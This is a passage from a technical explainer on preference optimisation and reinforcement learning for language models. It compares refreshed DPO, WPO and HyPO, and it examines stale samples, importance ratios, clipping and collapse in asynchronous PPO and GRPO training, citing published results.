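Verifiers avoid having to judge quality, but they exist only for some tasks. Xie and colleagues combined a check of the final answer with the model's own estimate of whether each step was correct. They searched over possible next steps in a solution and paired the most promising with the least promising. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, to 81.8%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 5.8 points, to 34.7%, on MATH, a harder set.

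Online DPO can worsen abilities that the preference labels don't measure. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on general instructions alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and general instructions together, with a verifier for math and the reward model for instructions, raised it to 57.3%. The combined training also gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly above the 62.8% from instructions alone.

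Automatic labels also break an assumption in the DPO derivation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with reward 1 beats one with reward 0.8 in only 55% of comparisons, but if a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as chosen, that response wins every time. DPO then no longer targets the policy π\* from the derivation.

### What remains of DPO's cost advantage

With eight responses of 1,000 tokens and networks of N parameters, as assumed earlier, refreshed DPO takes 32,000N operations per prompt with a verifier and 48,000N with a reward model. Standard DPO takes 16,000N on an existing pair, and GRPO takes 64,000N to 96,000N. Refreshed DPO takes fewer operations than GRPO because it trains on only two of the eight responses, which also reduces the memory needed for each training step.

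The saving in time is smaller, since both methods generate the same eight responses and generation takes most of the time. In Gao and colleagues' mathematics run with GRPO, training took a little over a fifth of the total time. Training on a quarter of the responses would have cut the total by roughly a sixth.

A longer interval reduces waiting time but not the number of operations. With S = 100, the generator waits for the last long response once per 100 updates, rather than at every update as in online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow with S but say it depends on the implementation.

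Refreshed DPO also has to compute the reference log-probabilities during training, so it loses the memory saving described earlier. A moving reference avoids some of this work because it is the same model as the generator. The log-probabilities from sampling can therefore serve as the reference log-probabilities, although the generating and training software compute slightly different values.

### Keeping the old pairs

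Some methods try to get part of the benefit without labelling new pairs. One is Song and colleagues' HyPO, which combines DPO with a KL penalty estimated from sampled responses. At each update, the software computes the log-ratio of each new response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the response has become much more likely than it was under the reference, the update lowers its probability in proportion to the log-ratio. This is a policy gradient with the negative log-ratio as the reward.

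Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers to save compute. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network, but unlike DPO, it must generate new responses for every update.

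Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) reweights the stored pairs instead of generating new ones. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that is larger when the current policy would be more likely to write those two responses. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive the weight from a thought experiment in which the current policy keeps generating pairs and the software discards any that are not in the dataset. Each remaining pair would appear in proportion to the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to its two responses.

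That product is too small to use as a weight for long responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10^−301. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 in this case. It also adjusts for how certain the model is at each token. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1, and if two are equally likely, each has 0.5. Any of these tokens would be typical of the policy, so WPO divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, which gives them all a weight of 1.

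Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback pairs, and neither model had generated any of them. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the standard deviation over five training runs in brackets where available.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 20.6% (0.7) | 28.2% (0.5) |
| WPO | 24.4% (1.4) | 33.8% (1.3) |
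| DPO, with responses from the model and GPT-4-turbo | 37.9% (1.2) | 44.2% (1.2) |
| WPO, with the same responses | 42.0% (1.7) | 45.8% (1.3) |

Reweighting helped, but less than new pairs did. For the last two rows, before training began, the SFT model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and labelled the responses. AlpacaEval compares a model's responses with GPT-4-turbo's, so part of the gain from new pairs may come from imitating GPT-4-turbo's style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy data.

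They also tested which response in a pair matters more. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the chosen response's probability was worse than plain DPO in most settings. This makes sense if on-policy data helps mainly by including mistakes the policy actually makes, because lowering the probability of a response it would never write barely changes its output.

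*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights are not a proper correction because they ignore how often the old model produced each response. Suppose the old model wrote A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the current policy would write each half the time. WPO gives both the same weight, so A still counts nine times as much as B. Importance ratios, which divide each response's current probability by its old one, would be 0.56 for A and 5 for B, making them count equally.

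The objection holds if the aim is to estimate an average over everything the current policy might write. WPO's thought experiment is meant only to match the policy's distribution among the stored pairs. The product of probabilities does that exactly if each distinct pair appears only once. The per-token version achieves neither aim. If one 100-token response has a typical token probability of 0.6 and another has 0.5, the first is about 80 million times as likely, but its weight is only 1.2 times as large. In practice, WPO gives slightly more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's own writing.

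Reweighting the pairs also doesn't add responses that the dataset lacks. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps DPO's objective of widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response can therefore still become less likely during training.

### Fixed pairs in published recipes

The openly documented model families Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both appear to have used fixed pairs for DPO. The Tulu 3 team computed the reference log-probabilities for its 70-billion-parameter model before DPO began, which is possible only if the pairs already exist. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count the preference pairs as part of the synthetic data, separately from the training runs. But two families are too few to tell how common refreshed DPO is, especially among companies that don't publish their methods.

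Both teams also used online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer who plans such a stage has less reason to refresh the pairs during DPO, since the model will get feedback on its own responses later. This mainly applies to skills that the later stage rewards. For open-ended writing, where no verifier exists, DPO may be the only stage that teaches the model what people prefer.

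## Stale samples inside PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO generate new responses throughout training, but the policy has often changed by the time it learns from them. Even when the policy hasn't changed, the software that generates responses may have sampled from slightly different probabilities than the training software computes.

### How old samples get in

The simplest cause of staleness is making several updates per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) gives four updates per refresh as a typical setting for GRPO (S = 4). Lanchantin and colleagues describe most open-source implementations as generating new samples for every update, so practice seems to vary. With four updates of 32 prompts each, the model answers all 128 prompts before the software trains on them, 32 at a time. Each response is used once, but the responses to the last 32 prompts are three updates old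 when they are used. PPO's repeated passes over a batch cause the same lag and also reuse the responses.

Lag also builds up when a system generates responses and trains at the same time. The policy may then go through several updates before a long response is finished.

The remaining cause is the numerical mismatch between the program that generates responses (such as vLLM) and the one that trains on them (such as FSDP). Gholipour and colleagues attribute it to differences in precision and in how the programs carry out the arithmetic. The mismatch is tiny for one token but adds up. If the two log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.01 per token, the difference over a 10,000-token response is typically about 1, which puts the response's importance ratio off by a factor of about 2.7. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training program hides this gap, because every ratio is then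 exactly 1 at the first update.

### Generating while training

An asynchronous system divides its GPUs into rollout workers, which only generate, and training workers, which only update the policy:

1. The rollout workers keep sampling responses and record the probability of each token.
2. A verifier or reward model scores each finished response, which then joins a queue.
3. The training workers make an update whenever the queue holds enough responses for a batch.
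4. Every few updates, the training workers send the new weights to the rollout workers.

A response's lag is the number of updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy that learns from it. Suppose the same version of the policy starts two responses. The policy gets one update while the short response is being written and two more while it waits in the queue, so its lag is 3. The long response takes six updates to write and also waits for two, so its lag is 8.

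*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls these two parts generation staleness and waiting staleness. A filter that rejected responses by total lag would mostly reject long ones, which may contain the most reasoning. The paper's PACE method counts waiting staleness in full but adjusts generation staleness according to how far the policy has drifted on the response's opening. It rejects more responses when the pool of finished responses is fuller. In mathematics experiments, PACE gave better validation results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

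Researchers used asynchronous training for other reinforcement learning problems long before applying it to language models. *GAC* (2026) traces it to the A3C and IMPALA systems. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* applied asynchronous training to iterative DPO.

AReaL is a well-known system for PPO-style training. Fu et al. (2025) tested it on mathematics and programming, where it trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs and produced final models that were as good or better. The presentation of *AReaL* gives an example in which one long response would hold up a synchronous batch for nearly two hours. AReaL limits staleness by balancing the numbers of rollout and training workers, and it uses a version of PPO adapted to old samples.

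Asynchronous training can reduce quality. Yan and colleagues found that PPO with a staleness of 5 learned more slowly per update and produced a worse final model. Their system, OPPO, gets most of its speed without letting whole batches go stale. It passes pieces of each response to the reward model while the policy is still generating the rest, which doesn't change the training data. It also starts a few more prompts than it needs, trains on the first responses to finish, and continues the unfinished ones after the update. These carried-over responses have no single behaviour policy, because different versions of the model generated the beginning and the end.

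OPPO trained 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as ordinary PPO. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model answering Stack Exchange questions reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300. The learning curves were nearly identical.

Running generation and training in parallel may save little time when the limit on lag is tight. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on four GPUs. Alternating between generation and training took 23.7 hours. Splitting the GPUs between the two, with a maximum lag of four updates, took 22.3 hours, and the training GPUs still spent 24% of their time waiting for responses.

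### Correcting for the lag

PPO uses the behaviour policy μ both as the denominator of the importance ratio and as the centre of the clipping interval. This works when μ is only a few updates old. When it is older, many tokens are already outside the interval before the policy has learned from the batch, so they contribute nothing.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separates the two roles. It measures the importance ratio against μ but centres the clipping on a more recent policy. For each token, the objective is

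$$\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\bar\rho_t A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}$$

where each policy symbol stands for the probability of that token given the text before it.

Suppose a token with an advantage of +1 had probability 0.1 under μ and has probability 0.3 under both the recent and current policies. The table compares the possible objectives with ε = 0.2.

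| Objective | Ratio used for clipping | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, measured against μ | 3 | No push, because 3 is above 1.2 |
| PPO, measured against the recent policy | 1 | A push of weight 1, with no correction for age |
| Separated roles | 1 | A push of weight 3 |

The paper tested these objectives with artificial delays on 16 video games. Both ordinary versions of PPO got worse with even a little staleness. The separated version's performance dropped little until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. With very stale data, though, clipping around μ was more stable. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, AReaL's version of PPO also separates the roles.

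The same split can correct for differences between the training and generation software. The first factor then compares the training program's probability with the one the generating program recorded, and clipping handles the updates made since.

The first factor can become very large for a token that used to be rare. Truncation limits it by replacing each weight w with min(w, c) for some cap c. Earlier reinforcement learning methods used such caps. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) mentions truncated importance sampling in one of them, ACER. CISPO, a more recent method for language models, also limits the ratio itself. PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the desired direction, whereas a truncated weight keeps the gradient but limits its size.

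Truncating the weights makes the gradient estimate less noisy but biases it. In the earlier example, response A was slightly better than B, and the exact weights of 1.8 and 0.2 gave the true gradient of +0.018. Still without a baseline, a cap of 1.5 gives an estimate of +0.003, too small but with the right sign. A cap of 1.2 gives −0.012, so the update would make the better response less likely. The right cap therefore depends on how far the policy has moved.

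A fixed clipping interval has a similar problem when lag varies between responses. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow interval holds back learning on the many recent tokens, while a wide one allows equally large policy changes on the few very old tokens. It proposes adapting the interval to staleness.

### Four refreshes instead of 1,024

Tian and colleagues tested how stale samples can get with their method, μ-GRPO, named after their symbol for the synchronisation interval (S here). Over 4,096 updates, ordinary GRPO with S = 4 refreshes its generator 1,024 times, while μ-GRPO with S = 1,024 refreshes it only four times.

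Each stage of μ-GRPO starts by generating eight responses to each of 32,768 prompts. The software then shuts down the generator and makes 1,024 updates on the stored responses. Both methods generate the same number of responses over the whole run, about a million. μ-GRPO saves time because the generator can use memory that training would otherwise occupy, and because the system rarely has to copy weights or wait for the last long response of a batch.

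Ordinary GRPO learns poorly from such old responses. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with S = 1,024, the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 excluded more and more tokens from the gradient as the policy moved away from μ. Training stayed stable, but accuracy levelled off early because so few tokens still contributed.

Widening the interval to between 0 and 5 restored the early progress, so the old responses still contained useful information. But the model collapsed partway through training. With a lower limit of 0, clipping never stops the policy from reducing the probability of tokens in low-scoring responses. Normally, a token that started with a probability of 0.5 would stop being pushed down at 0.4, but now it continues to be pushed towards zero.

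Tian and colleagues looked in low-scoring responses for the most suppressed tokens, those whose importance ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Removing only those tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after them did.

The later tokens matter because GRPO weights each one by its own ratio and ignores the ratio of the text before it. Suppose a wrong answer begins with a token that had a probability of 0.2 under μ and now has a probability of 0.00001. Its ratio is 0.00005, so its gradient is tiny. The next token has a probability of 0.5 under both policies, so its ratio is 1 and GRPO pushes its probability down at full strength, even though the current policy would almost never reach that token. An exact correction would also multiply by the first token's ratio, which gives a weight of 0.00005, so GRPO's push is 20,000 times too strong. These pushes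 can also damage the policy's answers to other prompts, because all tokens share the same parameters.

Tian and colleagues also prove that the mismatch in earlier text can be arbitrarily large even when a token's own ratio is 1. That doesn't mean training will collapse, so the experiment with removed tokens is the stronger evidence.

μ-GRPO keeps the wide interval but adds a rule called the negative-advantage veto. If a low-scoring response contains any token with a ratio below 0.0001, the software leaves the whole response out of that update. The rule removes little data. On average it excluded between 0.2% and 4% of tokens, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share was 15% in the first stage and below 0.4% in each later one.

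The upper limit on the ratio also affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% with a limit of 5, 47.8% with a limit of 10, and 43.6% with no limit.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with total training time in hours.

| Model | GRPO, S = 4 | GRPO, S = 1,024 | μ-GRPO, S = 1,024 | Speed-up of μ-GRPO over GRPO with S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) | 1.22 |
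| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) | 1.21 |

μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models, though three of those gains were below one percentage point. The average speed-up was 1.53 times, while the paper's abstract gives "around 2×". The largest speed-up came from Qwen3-Base-8B, the one model that lost accuracy. Without it, the average is about 1.35.

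Some results support the higher figure. On DeepSeek-7B, μ-GRPO reached ordinary GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast, though the full run was only 1.21 times as fast. In a programming test, it cut training time from 98.9 to 45.7 hours, with an accuracy of 38.6% versus GRPO's 39.3%.

μ-GRPO also worked in an asynchronous system. With a maximum lag of 1,024 updates, training took 17.4 hours instead of the 22.3 hours that asynchronous GRPO took with a maximum lag of four. Accuracy was almost the same, at 47.7% and 47.9%, and the training GPUs spent only 0.6% of their time waiting.

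Refreshing the responses more often still improved accuracy. When Tian and colleagues varied S for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the number of updates fixed, accuracy was 48.0% with four stages, 46.1% with two, and 45.7% with one. In the one-stage run, every response came from the starting model, as they do when DPO trains on pairs sampled from that model. That run was only 1.6 percentage points below ordinary GRPO, so verified responses from the starting model can stay useful for thousands of updates. All these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

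### Learning rate and collapse

How stale the data is depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, because larger updates move the policy further. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* studies how the synchronisation interval S and the learning rate η act together. Its experiments used ordinary GRPO, with no extra correction for lag, to train two Llama models (1 and 3 billion parameters) on competition mathematics and Qwen3-8B on a separate mathematics dataset.

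The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward suddenly collapsed. Both Llama models gave the same results.

| Learning rate | Llama, S = 8 | Llama, S = 16 | Llama, S = 32 | Qwen3-8B, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 × 10^−7 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 × 10^−7 | No collapse | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 10^−7 | No collapse | No collapse | 320 | No collapse |

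The largest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. Doubling S from 8 to 16 halved the largest stable rate for the Llama models, from 2 × 10^−7 to 10^−7. In later runs with S = 32, the 3-billion-parameter model was stable at 8 × 10^−8.

Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was proportional to 1/η and didn't depend on S. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10^−5 for Llama and 6.4 × 10^−5 for Qwen. This agreement is less exact than it looks because a collapse could be detected only at a refresh. With S = 32, a policy that failed after 10 updates would count as failing after 32.

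A lower learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. With S = 32, cutting the rate from 10^−6 to 10^−7 made the Llama runs last ten times as long before collapsing, but each update was a tenth as large. Rewards were still rising after 300 updates, so stopping there would have made the setting look safe. But at a rate of 8 × 10^−8, training continued for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

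The paper explains both patterns with a simplified model. Between refreshes, the gap between the policy and μ grows by about η per update, so the average gap is proportional to η(S − 1)/2. If the gap is large enough, errors from stale data can reinforce the policy's latest changes and keep it moving in one direction. The Adam optimiser takes steps of similar size even when gradients differ in size, so the distance the policy moves depends mainly on the sum of the learning rates. If the policy collapses after moving a fixed distance, the number of updates before collapse is proportional to 1/η. This explanation assumes that the direction persists from one refresh to the next, which the paper doesn't prove for real models.

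If the drift persists, successive gradients should point in similar directions. *GAC* stabilises training by controlling this alignment. However, the alignment is an unreliable warning sign of collapse. Close to the stability limit, the alignment in collapsing runs first fell to the level of the stable runs and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

The constants don't carry over to other set-ups. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a learning rate η of 10^−6, S = 1,024 and ordinary clipping. Their S × η was about 320 times the lowest value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet accuracy levelled off rather than collapsing. The experiments differed in model, data and other settings, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The 1/S rule also rests on the two small Llama models, because Qwen3-8B was tested at only one value of S. Most of the Llama settings were run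 only once.

### Is GRPO an on-policy algorithm?

The usual derivation of GRPO starts from the policy gradient, which requires samples from the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives nearly the same update without that requirement. It starts from the familiar objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight τ, but measures the penalty from the current policy $\pi_k$.

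As in the DPO derivation, the best policy for this objective has a simple formula, and the unknown constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. For the best policy π, any two responses satisfy

$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)} = r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)}$$

The paper squares the difference between the two sides, adds up these squares over all pairs in a group of K responses, and takes one gradient step to reduce the total. Before that step, the trained policy is identical to $\pi_k$, so both logarithms are zero and only the rewards remain. The step is proportional to

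$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. This is GRPO's update without the division by the standard deviation, the importance ratios or the clipping. Nothing in the derivation depends on who wrote the responses.

But the derivation doesn't show that the update will lead to a good policy. The paper gives a counterexample with three responses whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. If the old policy produced them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, the mean reward is 0.58, and the updates to their logits are proportional to −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second response's logit grows faster than the third's only because the old policy produced the second response more often, and repeated updates lead to a policy that always gives the second-best answer.

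The same paper compares the effects of importance ratios and clipping in experiments on school mathematics. Removing the ratios from the gradient but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, partly because clipping to between 0.8 and 1.2 leaves few tokens with ratios far from 1. Removing both led to collapse. Widening the interval to between 0.4 and 3 sped up training and kept it stable, except when all the responses came from the starting model. Tian and colleagues' results also suggest that the usual interval is too narrow for old data.

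Some other methods penalize low-scoring old responses less. AsymRE, developed at Meta, does this by lowering the baseline. With two correct and two wrong answers, the usual baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Lowering it to 0.4 changes them to +0.6 and −0.4. This has the same effect as also training the policy to imitate all four responses slightly, which keeps it closer to the policy that wrote them.

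Mroueh and colleagues approach the question from the policy gradient side. Their version of off-policy GRPO refreshes the generator every 10 updates but samples new responses for every update, so it never repeats a response. They prove a lower bound on the improvement from the current policy $\pi_k$ to a new policy π. For one prompt, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi)\;-\;2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)\;-\;2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\mu)$$

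Here J is the expected reward without a KL penalty, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under μ. $L_\mu(\pi)$ is the new policy's average advantage, estimated by weighting each of μ's responses by its whole-response importance ratio. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' response probabilities.

The theorem by Mroueh and colleagues limits how much worse the policy can get, but it can't guarantee an improvement, because the right-hand side of its bound is never positive. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that maximising the advantage improves the policy if μ stays close to it and the rewards in a group vary. When two policies differ by a distance of T, their expected rewards differ by at most T, so $L_\mu(\pi)$ is at most T/σ. The first penalty is 2(1 − σ)T/σ, which is at least T/σ because σ cannot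 exceed one half for rewards between 0 and 1. This calculation ignores a tiny constant that the method adds to the variance.

The experiments are better evidence that a little staleness is harmless. On school mathematics, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 45% accuracy with on-policy GRPO, which was unstable in training, and 50% when the generator was refreshed every 10 updates. On-policy GRPO also reached 50% once the software skipped groups with equal rewards, so the gain didn't require old samples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly identical results on harder problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they reached the same reward, and refreshing less often made training 1.35 times as fast.

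### Advantages for whole responses

GRPO arguably has less justification than PPO for reusing samples. The classical theory behind PPO guarantees an improvement if the policy stays close enough to μ, even with a separate ratio for each token. But that theory uses a separate advantage for each token too, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the resulting errors average out over many responses. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but only 20% of the time after a certain mistaken step. When a response recovers from the mistake, GRPO rewards the step along with everything else. Across many responses containing the step, however, the average reward is 0.3 below the baseline, so the model still learns to avoid it. Without clipping or division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is the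 same as with accurate token advantages.

The objection is stronger when few responses share the same beginning, which is normal for long responses. If an early mistake makes success impossible, an accurate value network predicts a reward of zero from then on. PPO therefore gives the later tokens advantages near zero, while GRPO gives them all the full negative advantage of the failed response. The effects of these negative advantages cancel only over many different continuations of the same text, and training rarely has more than one. The tokens that caused the collapses in Tian and colleagues' experiments were of this kind, so PPO might tolerate such old samples better. However, their experiments didn't include PPO, and its value network would also be predicting rewards for text that the policy now rarely generates.

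### Why the sampling probabilities matter

Importance ratios, clipping, truncation and the veto all require the probability that μ gave each token. The generator already computes these probabilities to sample, so μ-GRPO stores them with the responses. If responses average 1,000 tokens and each probability takes four bytes, one stage needs about 1 GB of storage. Keeping a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to recompute the probabilities later would take about 14 GB. Stored probabilities also work for a response generated by several versions of the policy, because each token's probability is recorded separately.

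A preference dataset from unknown authors contains only text and labels. Human writers have no token probabilities to record. If a language model wrote the responses, its developer may not have published the weights or the probabilities. Even someone with the right model would need to know the exact instructions and sampling settings it used. They would also need to know how the dataset's creators selected two responses from a larger set, since choosing the best and the worst changes how often each kind of response appears.

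A model fine-tuned on the dataset can estimate the missing probabilities, but small errors in each token's probability multiply over a long response.

DPO can still train on such a dataset because its loss doesn't contain μ. But without μ's probabilities, we can't calculate the weights needed to make the stored pairs represent samples from the current policy. When the model generates its own pairs, as in semi-online DPO, the software can record these probabilities, which makes the reweighting possible. Even then, as with WPO, reweighting can't add responses missing from the data.
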